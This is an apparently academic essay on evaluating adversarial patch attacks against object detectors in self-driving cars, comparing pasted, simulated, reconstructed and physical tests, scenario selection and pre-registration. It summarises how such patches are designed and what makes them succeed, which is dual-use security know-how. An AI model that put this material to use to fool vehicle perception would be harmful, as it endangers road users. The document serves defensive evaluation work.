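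The levels are useful only if nothing but the attacker's knowledge changes between them, so the evaluator should keep the attack method, the permitted change and the test pictures the same and remove one piece of knowledge at a time. It's best to test all four combinations of knowing or not knowing the data and the architecture, because RAND's figures show that the value of knowing one can depend on whether the attacker knows the other. The evaluator should also state, for each level, whether the attacker knows about the defence. The description of the attacker's data should specify whether it comes from the same collection, another source with the same categories, or an unrelated source, because "different" is too vague.

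Evaluators also need to decide how to count wrong guesses. Suppose attacks developed on three plausible surrogates succeed 10%, 20% and 60% of the time. An attacker who picks one at random and can't test it first has a 30% chance of success. An evaluator who reports only the 60% is assuming that the attacker knows which surrogate is best, perhaps because they can buy the product and try all three. That may be true of a car, but the scenario has to state this knowledge too.

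## Testing in images, simulators, reconstructed scenes and the physical world

After defining the attacker and what data they have, the evaluator has to choose how to stage the attack. To test whether a printed patch can hide a stop sign from a car's detector, for example, the evaluator can paste the patch into existing photographs, add it to a driving simulator, place it in a three-dimensional reconstruction of a real junction, or stick it on a real sign and photograph it. These methods can give very different results. In one comparison described below, patches pasted into close, oblique views worked about 60% of the time, while the same patches on real objects almost never worked.

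| Medium | What the evaluator controls | What it leaves out | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into images | The patch, its place and its size; the same image with and without it | Printing, the camera, other viewpoints | Patch too bright, too sharp or turned too squarely towards the camera |
| Simulator | Viewpoint, weather, light, traffic | Any particular real place | Models behave differently on artificial images |
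| Reconstruction of a real place | Viewpoint and distance | Changes in light, moving objects | Blur and slightly wrong viewpoints, worst for small objects |
| Photographs of a real patch | Little outdoors, more on a laboratory table | Every condition that nobody photographed | Few pictures, with several conditions changing at once |

### Volunteers with printed patches

In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) published what they believed was the first public collection of photographs of printed patches in ordinary places. They designed 60 patches to make detectors report an object that was not there, such as an apple or a suitcase. There was one patch for each combination of three detectors, two patch shapes and ten objects. Twenty volunteers then took 1,011 phone photographs of the patches in public places, from a variety of distances and angles.

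The researchers had also pasted each patch into 15 ordinary images. The table shows how often the patches fooled the detector they were designed for. Each picture counts as one attempt, which succeeds if the detector reports an object overlapping the patch.

| Detector | Intended object, pasted | Intended object, photographed | Any object, pasted | Any object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
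| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

The patches did much worse in the photographs, but this may be due more to their size than to printing. The pasted patches filled 5% to 25% of the image, while the photographed ones generally filled about 2%. Among Faster R-CNN patches that filled less than 10% of the image, the success rate for the intended object was 7% when pasted and 15% when photographed. Size alone could therefore explain the fall in that rate for this detector, but the rate for any object still halved, from 80% to 41%.

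The figures for "any object" are also hard to interpret, because the detectors often took square patches for kites and round ones for doughnuts, and a plain coloured disc might sometimes have had the same effect. APRICOT has no photographs of the same scenes without a patch, so nobody can check. It also provides little evidence about steep views, because only 1.5% of the photographs appear to show a patch from more than 45 degrees to the side. Researchers can't move the camera or replace the patches, but they can still use the photographs to test new defences, and *Segment and Complete* (2021) added an exact outline of every patch for that purpose.

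### A vase, two light bulbs and a square of paper

When volunteers choose the distance, angle and light, it is difficult to tell which of these made an attack fail. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, instead controlled the conditions tightly. They filmed a green vase on a table, with two-inch patches stuck to a sheet of clear plastic between the camera and the vase. They recorded 500 frames for each of the 20 combinations of five distances, two bulbs and two patch positions. They also filmed the vase with no patch and with a square of white paper.

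Small changes in lighting and patch position had large effects. With the vase 5 inches behind the plastic and one patch in place, the detector missed the vase in at least 480 of 500 frames under a halogen bulb but in none under an LED. With the vase at 15 inches under the LED, the same patch hid it in every frame when centred but in only 21 when slightly off-centre.

The paper was just as informative. It completely hid the vase in several conditions, simply by covering it. In another, the detector missed the bare vase in all 500 frames but found it every time the paper was there. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero therefore proposed a score that subtracts the detector's ordinary failures:

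score = average over all conditions of (detections without the patch − detections with it) ÷ frames

A score of 1 means the patch hid an object the detector otherwise always found, and a negative score means the patch helped the detector. Two of the three designed patches scored 0.54 and 0.42, but the third scored 0.14, which was worse than the 0.24 for blank white paper.

The experiment used one vase, and 500 frames of a motionless scene amount to little more than one observation. But testing a blank patch takes almost no effort in any medium, and it would have settled the doubt about APRICOT's kites and doughnuts.

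### Real signs with rendered patches

Pasting produces far more test images than volunteers can. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, took 14,651 road signs from 8,433 street photographs and worked out how a flat patch would look on each one. They used points on the sign's outline to calculate how to tilt and stretch the patch. To match the light, they changed each pixel value *P* of the patch to

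*P′* = *αP* + *β*

where *β* is the sign's dark level and *α* is the difference between its light and dark levels. On a sign in deep shade, the patch therefore comes out dark and low in contrast.

REAP renders patches onto images of real streets and signs. To check the rendering, the researchers photographed 44 pairs of signs with and without a printed patch, then measured how far the rendered patch's corners and colours differed from those of the photographed one. They didn't report whether detectors made the same mistakes on the rendered and photographed patches.

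To imitate the cruder digital tests common in earlier work, Hingun and colleagues placed a clean drawing of each sign type on a street photograph, rotated it by up to 15 degrees, and developed and tested patches on the resulting pictures. The table compares the results with those for REAP-S, a simpler version of their benchmark that sorts signs into 11 shapes and sizes. The patch is 10 inches square and the attacker knows the detector. Each attempt targets one sign that the detector found before the attack, and succeeds if the detector then misses or mislabels it. The hardened detectors' training included attacked images.

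| Detector | Success on drawn signs | Success on real signs |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, hardened | 43.9% | 5.1% |
| YOLOF, hardened | 73.4% | 12.7% |
| DINO, hardened | 22.6% | 0.1% |

The gap between drawn and real signs appeared only under attack, so testing the drawn signs without patches would not have revealed it. Without patches, Faster R-CNN missed 19.8% of the drawn signs and 20.2% of the real ones, and the other detectors were nearly as consistent. Lighting seems to explain a good part of the gap, since leaving out the lighting step raised the attack's success by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN.

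Hingun and colleagues conclude that success on synthetic signs doesn't predict success in realistic conditions. Braunegg and colleagues had been more optimistic, writing that an attacker could develop a patch digitally and have some confidence that it would work in the real world. The two papers disagree less than it seems, because in both cases the rankings mostly carried over even though the success rates didn't. The rankings of the six detectors in the table above match fairly well (Kendall's *τ* is 0.6). In APRICOT, *τ* is about 0.64 across the nine pairings of a patch's intended detector with the detector tested, counting any object as a success. But results on the synthetic signs poorly predicted which types of sign were vulnerable, and on those signs the hardened YOLOF looked as easy to fool as the ordinary Faster R-CNN when it was about three times as resistant.

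On the full REAP benchmark, which has 100 types of sign, two 10-by-20-inch patches made the ordinary detectors miss 50% to 73% of signs. The patch sizes are approximate because the researchers had to assume one standard size for each type of sign. Each photograph also shows its sign from only one position, so REAP can't measure how a patch's effect changes as a car approaches.

### Simulated scenes

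A simulator lets the evaluator put the camera anywhere. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that covers a person's clothes and accessories with patterns that make a detector miss the person or report something else, such as a dog. The paper also introduces AttackScenes, a set of 20 virtual scenes, half indoors and half outdoors. Each scene has 18 cameras and three levels of light, so the evaluator can test every pattern in the same 1,080 views.

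They then dressed volunteers in the same patterns and photographed them in five real places. They report similar trends, and for standing people the results are close. One detector recognised 7% of the camouflaged figures in the simulator and 17% in the photographs. For sitting people, the figures were 46% and 22%. In the simulator, sitting down largely spoiled the camouflage because it hid some of the patterns, but in the photographs it made little difference. An evaluator who used AttackScenes to choose the hardest pose for the attacker would probably have chosen wrongly.

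*CARLA-GEAR* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2024) automated the process for driving. It puts a patch on a simulated billboard or the back of a truck, moves the car and the traffic around, and saves the images with exact labels. Generating 50 images takes about eight minutes. The tool can test detectors, models that estimate distance, and models that label every pixel. The published collection covers ten situations, each with 50 test images in three versions, one with a patch designed for the model, one with a random pattern, and one with no patch. Any difference in results between the versions must then come from what is on the billboard or truck.

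Three patch-detection methods did well in most of these situations but badly in two billboard scenes and behind the truck. Someone who had tested only the other seven situations would have concluded that the methods were reliable.

A simulator's weather controls are useful only if the evaluator uses them. Nesti and colleagues tried five kinds of weather, found that they hardly affected the attacks, and used a clear noon from then on. Their result covers only mild weather, because they left out night, fog and heavy rain, which the models had not been trained on. They also had to adjust three of the models to the simulator's images before testing them. This is a drawback of artificial images, because an adjusted model is not quite the one a manufacturer would deploy.

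A simulated scene can also contain a pasted patch. According to *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), the seventh evaluation in DARPA's GARD programme added patches to finished images from the CARLA simulator. For the paper, researchers later put the patches into the simulator itself, so that its lights and materials affected them. They first had to rebuild all 20 scenes, because the released images lacked the necessary records.

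More recent tests use simulators to produce continuous video. *AD²* (2026) records video from three cameras on a simulated self-driving car at 20 frames a second, with separate routes for training and testing. It apparently adds the attacks to the frames after recording, in which case the car can't react to them.

### Putting a flat patch into a reconstructed place

In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) try to combine a real place with a movable camera. They use 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a place as many soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs. A computer adjusts the blobs until pictures drawn from them match photographs taken from many sides. It can then draw the place from positions where nobody took a photograph.

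An existing attack method first designs a patch for one picture, which Yuan and Zhang call the anchor view. Getting this patch into the reconstruction is the hard part, because the anchor view shows it from only one angle and many arrangements of blobs would look right only from there. For example, the patch might become a coloured film floating in front of the sign.

Yuan and Zhang prevent this by limiting what the computer may change. It can recolour the blobs on the object's surface and change their opacity, but it can't move them. It also adds new blobs to reproduce the patch's fine detail, starting them on a plane fitted to the front of the object and keeping them close to it. The computer then minimises a weighted sum:

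total error = mismatch inside the patch + changes outside it + stray colour and haze in other views + distance from the surface

When the researchers removed the constraints that hold the patch to the surface, the anchor view matched better but the depths in other views became less accurate. A convincing image from one viewpoint is therefore not enough to show that the patch is in the right place.

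After this step, the attacker can't change the patch, even for a new viewpoint, just as someone who has stuck a patch on a sign can't adjust it for each passing car.

### The operational envelope

The purpose of all this is to find out where a fixed patch works. Let *θ* describe one way of viewing the object: the direction in which the camera points, its position relative to the object, and its lens settings. Let Θ be all the viewing conditions under study, and let *S*(*θ*) be 1 if the attack succeeds under condition *θ* and 0 if it fails. The operational envelope is then

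*E* = {*θ* ∈ Θ : *S*(*θ*) = 1}

It is the set of viewing conditions under which the fixed patch succeeds. The evaluator estimates it by testing many conditions, grouping them by distance or angle, and reporting a success rate for each group. The estimate covers only the conditions in Θ.

Here is an invented envelope for a patch that hides a roadside sign. The angle is measured from straight in front of the sign.

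| Distance | 0–15° | 15–30° | 30–60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | Works | Works | Fails |
| 10–20 m | Works | Fails | Fails |
| 20–40 m | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The overall success rate depends on how many observations fall in each cell:

overall rate = sum over all cells of (share of observations in the cell × success rate in the cell)

An evaluator who takes the same number of pictures in every cell gets 33%, but would get 100% by taking pictures only within 10 metres and 30 degrees.

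If a car passes the sign with its camera 3.5 metres to one side, the sign is nearly straight ahead at first, but the angle grows to 15 degrees at 13.5 metres and 30 degrees at 7 metres. The patch works between 20 and 13.5 metres and again between 10 and 7 metres. At a constant speed, those two ranges contain about 27% of the frames between 40 and 5 metres. If the car is one lane farther over, 7 metres to the side, the patch never works, because the angle is already 20 degrees when the car comes within 20 metres.

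All of these rates describe the same patch and the same detector. A reader can't compare two published rates without knowing where the cameras were, and an evaluator who has the envelope can calculate the rate for any lane. (Whether 27% of frames is enough to change what the car does is a separate, system-level question.)

### Renders against photographs

To test whether results in the reconstructed scenes match those in the physical world, Yuan and Zhang printed patches for seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They took an average of about 305 photographs of each object. For every photograph of a patch, they estimated the camera's position and rendered the reconstructed scene from there. Each view counts as one attempt, which succeeds if an image classifier gives the label the attacker wanted.

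For comparison, they also tilted and scaled the flat patch to match each view and pasted it onto a render of the clean scene. Because both methods used the same reconstructed background, the comparison isolates the effect of how the patch was added to the image.

| Distance | Viewing angle | Photographs | AdvScene | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
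| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 53.4% | 47.2% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

Yuan and Zhang define agreement as 100% minus the difference between the two success rates. Before rounding, the overall success rates were 45.26% for the photographs, 45.96% for AdvScene and 51.72% for the pasted patches. Agreement with the photographs is therefore 99.30% for AdvScene and 93.54% for the pasted patches.

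The pasted patches' worst error was in close views from more than 45 degrees, where they seemed to work 60% of the time but real patches almost never worked. Yuan and Zhang explain that pasting can preserve a front-facing appearance that a real patch loses when the camera sees it from the side. This error is serious for evaluators because it could lead them to report a danger that isn't there.

### What 99.30% can hide

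The agreement figure compares two averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel. In the table, the pasted patches' errors range from 16 points too low to 60 points too high, yet their overall agreement is above 93%. Calculating agreement for each of the eight rows and averaging the results equally gives about 94% for AdvScene and 81% for pasting. This is a fairer picture of both methods and shows a larger advantage for AdvScene.

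AdvScene is weak beyond 3 metres, where it overestimated the real success rate by 15 to 17 points and the pasted patches gave results closer to the real rate. Yuan and Zhang suggest that small errors in the reconstruction or the camera position matter more when the object covers few pixels. They treat the comparison as a calibration and base their main conclusions on near and medium distances.

The figure also doesn't show whether the renders and photographs agree view by view. Suppose a patch works in 45 of 100 photographs and 45 of the 100 matching renders. The average agreement is 100% even if the two sets of 45 have no views in common. In that case, the photographs and renders agree on only the 10 views where both failed. Two unrelated series of results with AdvScene's overall rates would agree on about half the views. The separate rows rule out the most extreme mismatches, particularly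 in the close, steep views where nearly everything failed. But a table counting the pairs where the patch works in both, neither, only the photograph or only the render would be much more informative than an average.

In the table, patches viewed at steep angles almost always failed within 1 metre but had the highest success rate of all between 1 and 3 metres. The seven objects may be unevenly spread over the rows, so the change may partly reflect different objects rather than different distances. It would be unwise to conclude from this table that a steep angle generally protects a sign.

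### Eighty-seven scenes

Yuan and Zhang then applied the method to 59 scenes from CO3D, a public collection of objects filmed from many sides, and 28 scenes with traffic signs from the self-driving car company Waymo's driving recordings. They designed one patch per scene and rendered 2,457 views of it, varying nine conditions such as distance, height and zoom. For attacks meant to cause any wrong answer or hide an object, they subtracted the failure rate in the same views without a patch, much as Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero had recommended.

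In the CO3D scenes, the patches worked best near the anchor view and usually lost much of their effect as the camera moved away. Attacks that had to produce one particular wrong label were the most fragile. Rolling the camera around its own axis had little effect, because the patch keeps its size and shape in the image. Larger patches worked more often but still failed at unfavourable distances and angles. Patches optimised for the anchor view alone hardly worked anywhere else, while those designed to withstand changes in position and scale worked from a much wider range of viewpoints.

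In the Waymo scenes, where the patches were meant to hide signs, the effect weakened faster and unevenly. Cars pass roadside signs on one side, so a sign could become more oblique when the camera moved one way but not the other. The two detectors also had different envelopes in the same scenes, so similar results at the anchor view did not mean similar risk.

The Waymo results are less well supported than the CO3D ones. Yuan and Zhang checked the renders against photographs only for a classifier and one kind of attack, and the renders were least accurate beyond 3 metres. A car's camera is usually farther than that from a road sign. For the camera, the sign's size in pixels is what matters, so a large sign at 10 metres may be no harder to reconstruct than a book at 2 metres, but nobody has shown this. The researchers also varied one condition at a time, so their results show how success changes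 with distance or with angle but don't cover every combination of the two. The example with two lanes shows how much the combination can matter.

In another experiment, the researchers designed a patch for an object in one CO3D scene and put it on an object of the same kind in a different scene. The patch produced the intended label hardly more often than no patch at all. Their main results therefore apply to an attacker who prepares for one particular place.

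Yuan and Zhang restrict AdvScene to flat, printed patches in mostly static scenes, so it doesn't cover three-dimensional objects, changing screens or bending cloth. They also leave out changes in light, shadow, weather, motion blur and how ink reflects light. They test models that use ordinary colour images, not complete driving systems with radar or lidar. Light is probably the most important omission, given how a change of bulb affected the patch in front of the vase.

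### Matching the medium to the claim

Patches pasted into images are good for comparing defences on thousands of objects, provided the evaluator matches each patch to the light and angle of the scene, as REAP does. They can also expose weaknesses worth investigating, but they are poor evidence of how often an attack would succeed on a road.

A simulator is the best choice for a claim about cause, such as whether fog weakens an attack, because the evaluator can change the fog and nothing else. A simulated car can also brake or steer in response to what it detects, which still photographs don't allow. A reconstructed scene is better for a claim about a particular place, such as where on the approach to a certain junction a patch would hide a sign. Its results are trustworthy only at distances where someone has checked them.

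Only a physical test can show that a printed patch works on a real camera, and one clear success is enough to show that it can. But a physical test may still use a stand-in for the real target. *RAUCA* (2024), a study of car camouflage, simulated 16 kinds of weather and then another 16 that were not used to design the pattern, but its physical test used photographs of model cars at one-twelfth scale. A model 1 metre from the camera fills as many pixels as the full-size car at 12 metres, so this is a reasonable test of printing and viewing angle. It is much weaker evidence about haze or sunlight on real bodywork.

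Physical tests are also the only way to find out how far to trust the other media, and this takes fewer photographs than one might think. The evaluator picks a random sample of the simulated views, photographs the real patch under the same conditions, and calculates

corrected rate = rate in all simulated views + (rate in the photographs − rate in the matching simulated views)

Suppose an attack succeeds in 40% of 10,000 simulated views, and the evaluator photographs the real attack in 100 of those views. The attack works only in simulation in 10 of the 100 and only in the photograph in 2. The simulation thus overstates the success rate by 8 points, and the corrected rate is 32%, with a standard error of about 3.4 points. Using the photographs alone would give a standard error of 4.7 points, and the evaluator would need about 190 of them to reduce it to 3.4.

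This works only if the simulation is accurate for individual views. If the simulation and the photographs had disagreed on 40 views, with 24 in one direction and 16 in the other, the correction would still be 8 points and the average agreement would still be 92%. But the standard error would rise to 6.3 points, and the evaluator would do better to use the photographs alone.

The photographs have to be independent, and it helps to sample each range of distance and angle separately, since a correction measured at 2 metres may be wrong at 20. If the evaluator can take extra photographs, the best places for them are the predicted edge of the envelope and the distance at which the car has to start braking, because a small error there can change the conclusion. The evaluator should report results from these extra photographs separately, since including deliberately chosen views would distort the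 corrected rate.

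## Selecting a set of scenarios and recording the reasons

Photographing a random sample of views can correct a simulator's success rate for one attack. But a manufacturer wants to know about the whole system, which people could attack in dozens of ways. The evaluator therefore has to choose a set of scenarios, and the main result depends heavily on that choice.

### Three aims, three answers

An evaluator may choose scenarios to represent expected use, find the worst case, or cover the different kinds of attack. In a hypothetical example, three kinds of attacker try to hide a stop sign from a car's camera.

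| Attacker | Success rate | Expected share of attacks | Rate × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the camera's own model | 80% | 0.05 | 4.0% |
| Develops a sticker on a surrogate model | 20% | 0.25 | 5.0% |
| Copies a published sticker | 5% | 0.70 | 3.5% |

The expected success rate is the sum of the last column, 12.5%. The worst case is 80%. Coverage is a list rather than a rate, and shows what the evaluator tested (three kinds of sticker attack) and what they didn't (such as bags, false signs and bright lights).

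None of these answers can replace another. A manufacturer deciding how much to spend on repairs might use the 12.5%, but it would be a poor answer for someone asking what happens if the model leaks. The plain average of the three rates, 35%, is useful for neither purpose. Adding two more copied stickers that also worked 5% of the time would lower the average to 23% without making the camera any safer.

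### Where the weights could come from

Testers can use weather records to weight scenarios with rain or fog, but few records exist of attacks on car cameras. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Hamon and Junklewitz (2023) define risk as the likelihood of an event multiplied by its impact. They say the likelihood of an attack on traffic signs is hard to estimate because nobody has good data on attackers' motives or what they would gain.

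Cost is one partial substitute. An attacker who can choose among several attacks would prefer the one with the largest value of

success rate × gain − cost

Suppose copying a sticker costs $10 and obtaining the model costs $50,000. Having the model raises the success rate by 75 percentage points, so it is worth buying only if a successful attack is worth more than about $67,000 to the attacker. Giving the stolen-model scenario a small weight is therefore plausible if the attacker is a vandal, but not if the attacker is a hostile government.

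Hamon and Junklewitz provide some evidence about effort from their attempt to reproduce GRAPHITE, a published method for designing patches for traffic signs. Although they were specialists and had the original code, they had to repair faults in it and work out settings that the paper didn't describe. They eventually matched the digital results fairly well, but they couldn't reliably produce printed patches that worked, even in a laboratory. They conclude that this difficulty should lower assessments of the threat for now. That is reasonable, but the effort falls sharply once someone publishes working code, so a weight based on it may soon be out of date.

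The weights can also change because of the test. If attackers learn which attack works best, some of them will switch to it. Suppose 20% of attackers can do this and the rest follow the original shares. The expected success rate rises from 12.5% to

0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 12.5% = 26%

Repairs can have the same effect. Stopping every copied sticker would lower the original average by 3.5 points, while halving the success of attackers who have the model would lower it by only 2. Judged by the average, stopping the copied stickers is the better repair, even though their users may then switch to a stronger attack.

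An evaluator who can't justify exact weights can report a range. If the only defensible estimate is that at most 5% of attackers have the model, the expected rate lies between 5% (everyone copies a sticker) and 23% (5% have the model and everyone else uses a surrogate). The range is less precise than 12.5% but much easier to defend.

### Listing the attackers

To cover the kinds of attack, an evaluator first needs a list of them. Assion, Schlicht and colleagues (2019), from Volkswagen and the German company neurocat, complained in *The Attack Generator* that researchers published attacks one at a time and that new ones often looked like random picks from an unlimited supply. They proposed building attacks from interchangeable parts instead.

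They start with a list of the attacker's options. These are the main ones that concern the scenario:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Desired error | Any error; one fixed output; removing one type of object; changing an object's size or position |
| Where the attack should work | One image; one kind of situation, such as snowy days; nearly everywhere |
| How it should avoid notice | Small numerical change; change that people overlook; plausible output; passing software that looks for attacks |
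| Knowledge of the model | Full; scores for each answer; a limited number of queries; final answers only; no access to the output |
| Knowledge of the data | Training data; similar data |
| Route | Digital; physical |

The options for the desired error are useful because "make the model fail" can mean very different things on a road. An attacker might make the model report an empty street whatever the camera sees, miss only the pedestrians, or report the pedestrians as smaller so that they seem farther away.

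Assion and colleagues then turn the choices into a mathematical problem. In a typical case, the attacker looks for the permitted change *δ* that minimises

average over images of *l*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y\**) + *γ* × size of *δ*

Here *l* measures how far the model's output is from the one the attacker wants, and *γ* sets how much the attacker cares about keeping the change small. Replacing *y\** changes the desired error, replacing the images changes where the attack should work, and replacing the measure of size changes how the attack avoids notice. Each new part can be combined with the existing ones to produce a family of attacks.

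To demonstrate this, they modified a published attack on a model that labels every pixel of a street scene. In one version they changed the attack's goal to enlarging pedestrians, and in another they changed its method from altering colours to shifting pixels. They show sample pictures of both new attacks, each designed for a single image, but give no success rates, so the experiment shows that the parts can be exchanged but not how strong the resulting attacks are.

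Choosing one option from each row of the table gives 4 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 960 combinations. Many make little sense, and nobody could test them all on a track. Five scenarios could be enough to include every option at least once, because the longest row has five options. Including every pair of options from different rows would take at least 20 scenarios (5 × 4). An evaluator can use these numbers to decide how much coverage to aim for, then replace combinations that no attacker could carry out.

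The list omits conspicuous attacks, such as a bag over a sign or an obviously false sign, because Assion and colleagues treat being unnoticeable as a key premise of the attacks they cover. It also describes success by the model's output, not by what the car does. An evaluator of a deployed camera should add rows for attacks that don't need to be subtle and for system-level success.

### Five hundred and seventy-six ways to search

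Even when the scenario is fixed, many algorithms can search for the attack. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2023), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, took eight well-known algorithms apart and recombined the pieces. They used four ways of measuring the model's error, three ways of deciding which input values matter most, three measures of the change's size, four procedures for taking steps, and two optional steps that could each be on or off. This gives

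4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576

attacks, of which 568 were new.

They tested the attacks on seven datasets. Three contain small images (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10), and the others concern phishing, malware and network intrusions. They also counted computing time as part of the attacker's budget:

budget used = size of the change + *θ* × computing time

With *θ* = 0, time is free, as in most research. A larger *θ* describes an attacker in more of a hurry.

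To compare the attacks, Sheatsley and colleagues plotted the model's accuracy under each attack against the budget used. They drew another curve through the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each budget, which represents an imaginary attacker who always picks the best available method. They scored each real attack by the area between its curve and this lowest-accuracy curve. No single attack was best at every budget.

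The rankings also depended on the dataset and on how the model was trained. The CIFAR-10 rankings didn't match those from any other dataset. When the researchers measured an attack's change to the input by the largest change to any single value, the rankings on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST agreed almost perfectly, as did those on the two network-intrusion datasets. Training the model to resist attacks could change the order completely. In one MNIST comparison, the ten best attacks on the ordinary model had a median rank of 445th out of 576 on the hardened one.

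This is good evidence against testing a defence only with the attack that worked best on the undefended model. An evaluator should search with several quite different algorithms and repeat the search after every change to the model.

All 576 algorithms tested the same scenario, in which the attacker had full knowledge of the model, could change its digital input, and accepted any wrong answer. A camera that withstood all of them would have passed a thorough test of that scenario, but might still fail when someone put up a false sign. Evaluators need to vary both the scenarios and the attack algorithms, and should report how many of each they tried.

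### How a filter changes the claim

After choosing a scenario, evaluators usually discard some of the test cases. This is often sensible, but the result then applies only to the kind of case they kept.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) studies collaborative perception, in which cars share sensor data so that each can detect more than its own sensors allow. The attacker controls one of the cars and falsifies the data it shares. This makes a victim car place a nearby vehicle up to half a metre from its true position in each frame. Over several frames, the victim's software may wrongly predict that the vehicle is about to move into the victim's lane.

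The researchers tested this attack on driving recorded in a simulator and on real roads. They kept only cases in which the other vehicle started within 10 metres of the victim, which left 102 of 120 simulated scenarios (85%). They counted a case as dangerous if the victim's software predicted that the two vehicles would come within 3 metres of each other. Between 19% and 50% of the simulated cases were dangerous, depending on the victim's software and the attacker's knowledge, as were between 7% and 11% of the real ones.

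A result of 50% in the 102 cases doesn't mean 50% of the original 120. The general formula is

overall rate = share kept × rate among those kept + share removed × rate among those removed

The overall success rate would be 42.5% if the attack failed in all 18 missing cases and 57.5% if it succeeded in all of them. Failure is more likely in these cases because the vehicles were farther away, but only testing could confirm this. Neither figure is the chance of danger on an ordinary drive, since the 120 scenarios weren't a random sample of driving.

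An appendix describes a different filter, which requires the other vehicle to be less than 8 metres away about a second after the attack ends. According to the appendix, the 102 cases come from only 13 driving scenarios, with an average distance of 4.8 metres. Cases from the same scenario probably have similar results. A 50% danger rate would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points if the 102 cases were independent, but about 14 points if all cases from the same scenario had the same result, because the study would then in effect have only 13 observations.

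Starting so close also makes the 3-metre limit easier to reach. Against one victim model, an attacker with full knowledge of the prediction software reduced the average predicted distance by only 0.23 metres in the simulated cases, but 24.5% of those cases were dangerous. In the real recordings, the same kind of attack reduced the distance by 0.72 metres, but only 11.1% of cases were dangerous. The most likely reason is that the vehicles in the real recordings were farther apart to begin with, at about 7.1 metres instead of 4.6. The lower danger rate therefore doesn't show that the attack works less well on real data.

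Filtering can be justified. In a separate test of single frames, Zhang, Zhang and Mao kept only vehicles that the system detected correctly without an attack. They also chose equal numbers of easy, moderate and hard cases, because otherwise most of the sample would have been close, clearly visible vehicles. Both choices are good for studying the attack, but the equal split doesn't match the mix on a road. Evaluators should therefore report how many cases they started with, how many each rule removed, and the result for each difficulty group.

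### Choosing after seeing the results

A filter is much more dangerous when the evaluator chooses it after looking at the results. Suppose an evaluator tests ten scenarios with 20 attempts each, and the attack's true success rate is 10% in all of them. By chance alone, there is a 76% probability that at least one scenario will show a success rate of 20% or more, and a 73% probability that at least one will show no successes. The same tests would therefore often let someone selling a defence report 0% or someone promoting the attack report 20%.

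Zhang, Zhang and Mao mention a small example of this problem. In simulated driving, the attacker searched for roads on which the victim would brake unnecessarily. When the researchers reran the attack on roads the search had picked, the victim didn't always brake. Some of those roads had probably looked vulnerable partly by luck.

Test conditions offer many more opportunities for selection. GRAPHITE designs its patches to withstand certain simulated changes in viewpoint and light. In Hamon and Junklewitz's version, the patches worked in 75% of images altered with those changes but only 55% of images altered with different ones. In another experiment, the success rate fell from 70% to 7% when the researchers rotated the patch slightly, changed its colour, increased the image's brightness and saturation, and tilted the view. These figures are useful when reported together, but an evaluator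 who reported only one could make the attack seem much more or less effective.

The measure of success can also determine which attack ranks highest. Sheatsley and colleagues first ranked attacks on MNIST by the budget they needed to push accuracy below 1%. The known attacks DeepFool and FAB never reached that threshold, so they counted as failures, even though both reduced accuracy dramatically with almost no change to the images. Someone who chose the 1% threshold after seeing these results could have made two of the most efficient attacks look useless.

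The best protection is to record the choices in a written plan before running the test. The plan should list the scenarios, the filters, the measure of success, the number of attempts and the rule for stopping. Someone other than the evaluator should keep a dated copy. If the evaluator later changes the plan, the report should give the original choice, the new one and the reason for the change.

A fixed plan should limit the resources for the search, such as four algorithms and two weeks of computing, but let the evaluator adapt the attack within those limits, because a real attacker would adapt to the system. The evaluator then measures the strongest attack again in fresh attempts, so that luck in the search doesn't inflate its result. The evaluator should report any unexpected finding as a discovery and test it separately.

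An evaluator who writes a plan in advance can still commit, in good faith, to a weak scenario that any attacker could easily avoid. Readers therefore need the reasons for each choice as well as the plan.

### One complete justification

The record below is for a hypothetical car that brakes for stop signs. The camera, tracker and braking rate come from earlier examples, and the other measurements are invented.

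| Entry | What the evaluator writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | This test looks for the worst case from one kind of attacker. In dry daylight at 50 km/h, stickers on a stop sign stop the car from braking in time on fewer than 5% of approaches, if the attacker doesn't have the camera's model. |
| Basic properties | The detector finds an unaltered sign from 45 metres, when it is 17 pixels wide. The car must begin braking at 28 metres, about 37 frames later. The tracker accepts a sign after 6 frames of steady detection. At 30 km/h, stickers would have to work for about 126 frames, so 50 km/h favours the attacker. |
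| Attacker | The attacker wants cars to drive through a junction. They can buy the car, watch when it brakes, and download public detectors and photographs of signs. They can put flat stickers on the sign but can't alter the car. |
| Alternatives rejected | Faint changes to every pixel require access to the car's computer. A bag is cheaper than stickers and hides the sign from any camera, so a separate test covers missing signs. False signs need a different measure of success and also have their own test. Bright lights remain untested because we lack the equipment. We test attackers who have the model on images only, and report the result separately. |
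| Data | The manufacturer trained the detector on private recordings. We develop the stickers on public photographs. The test uses new signs at locations that appear in neither collection. |
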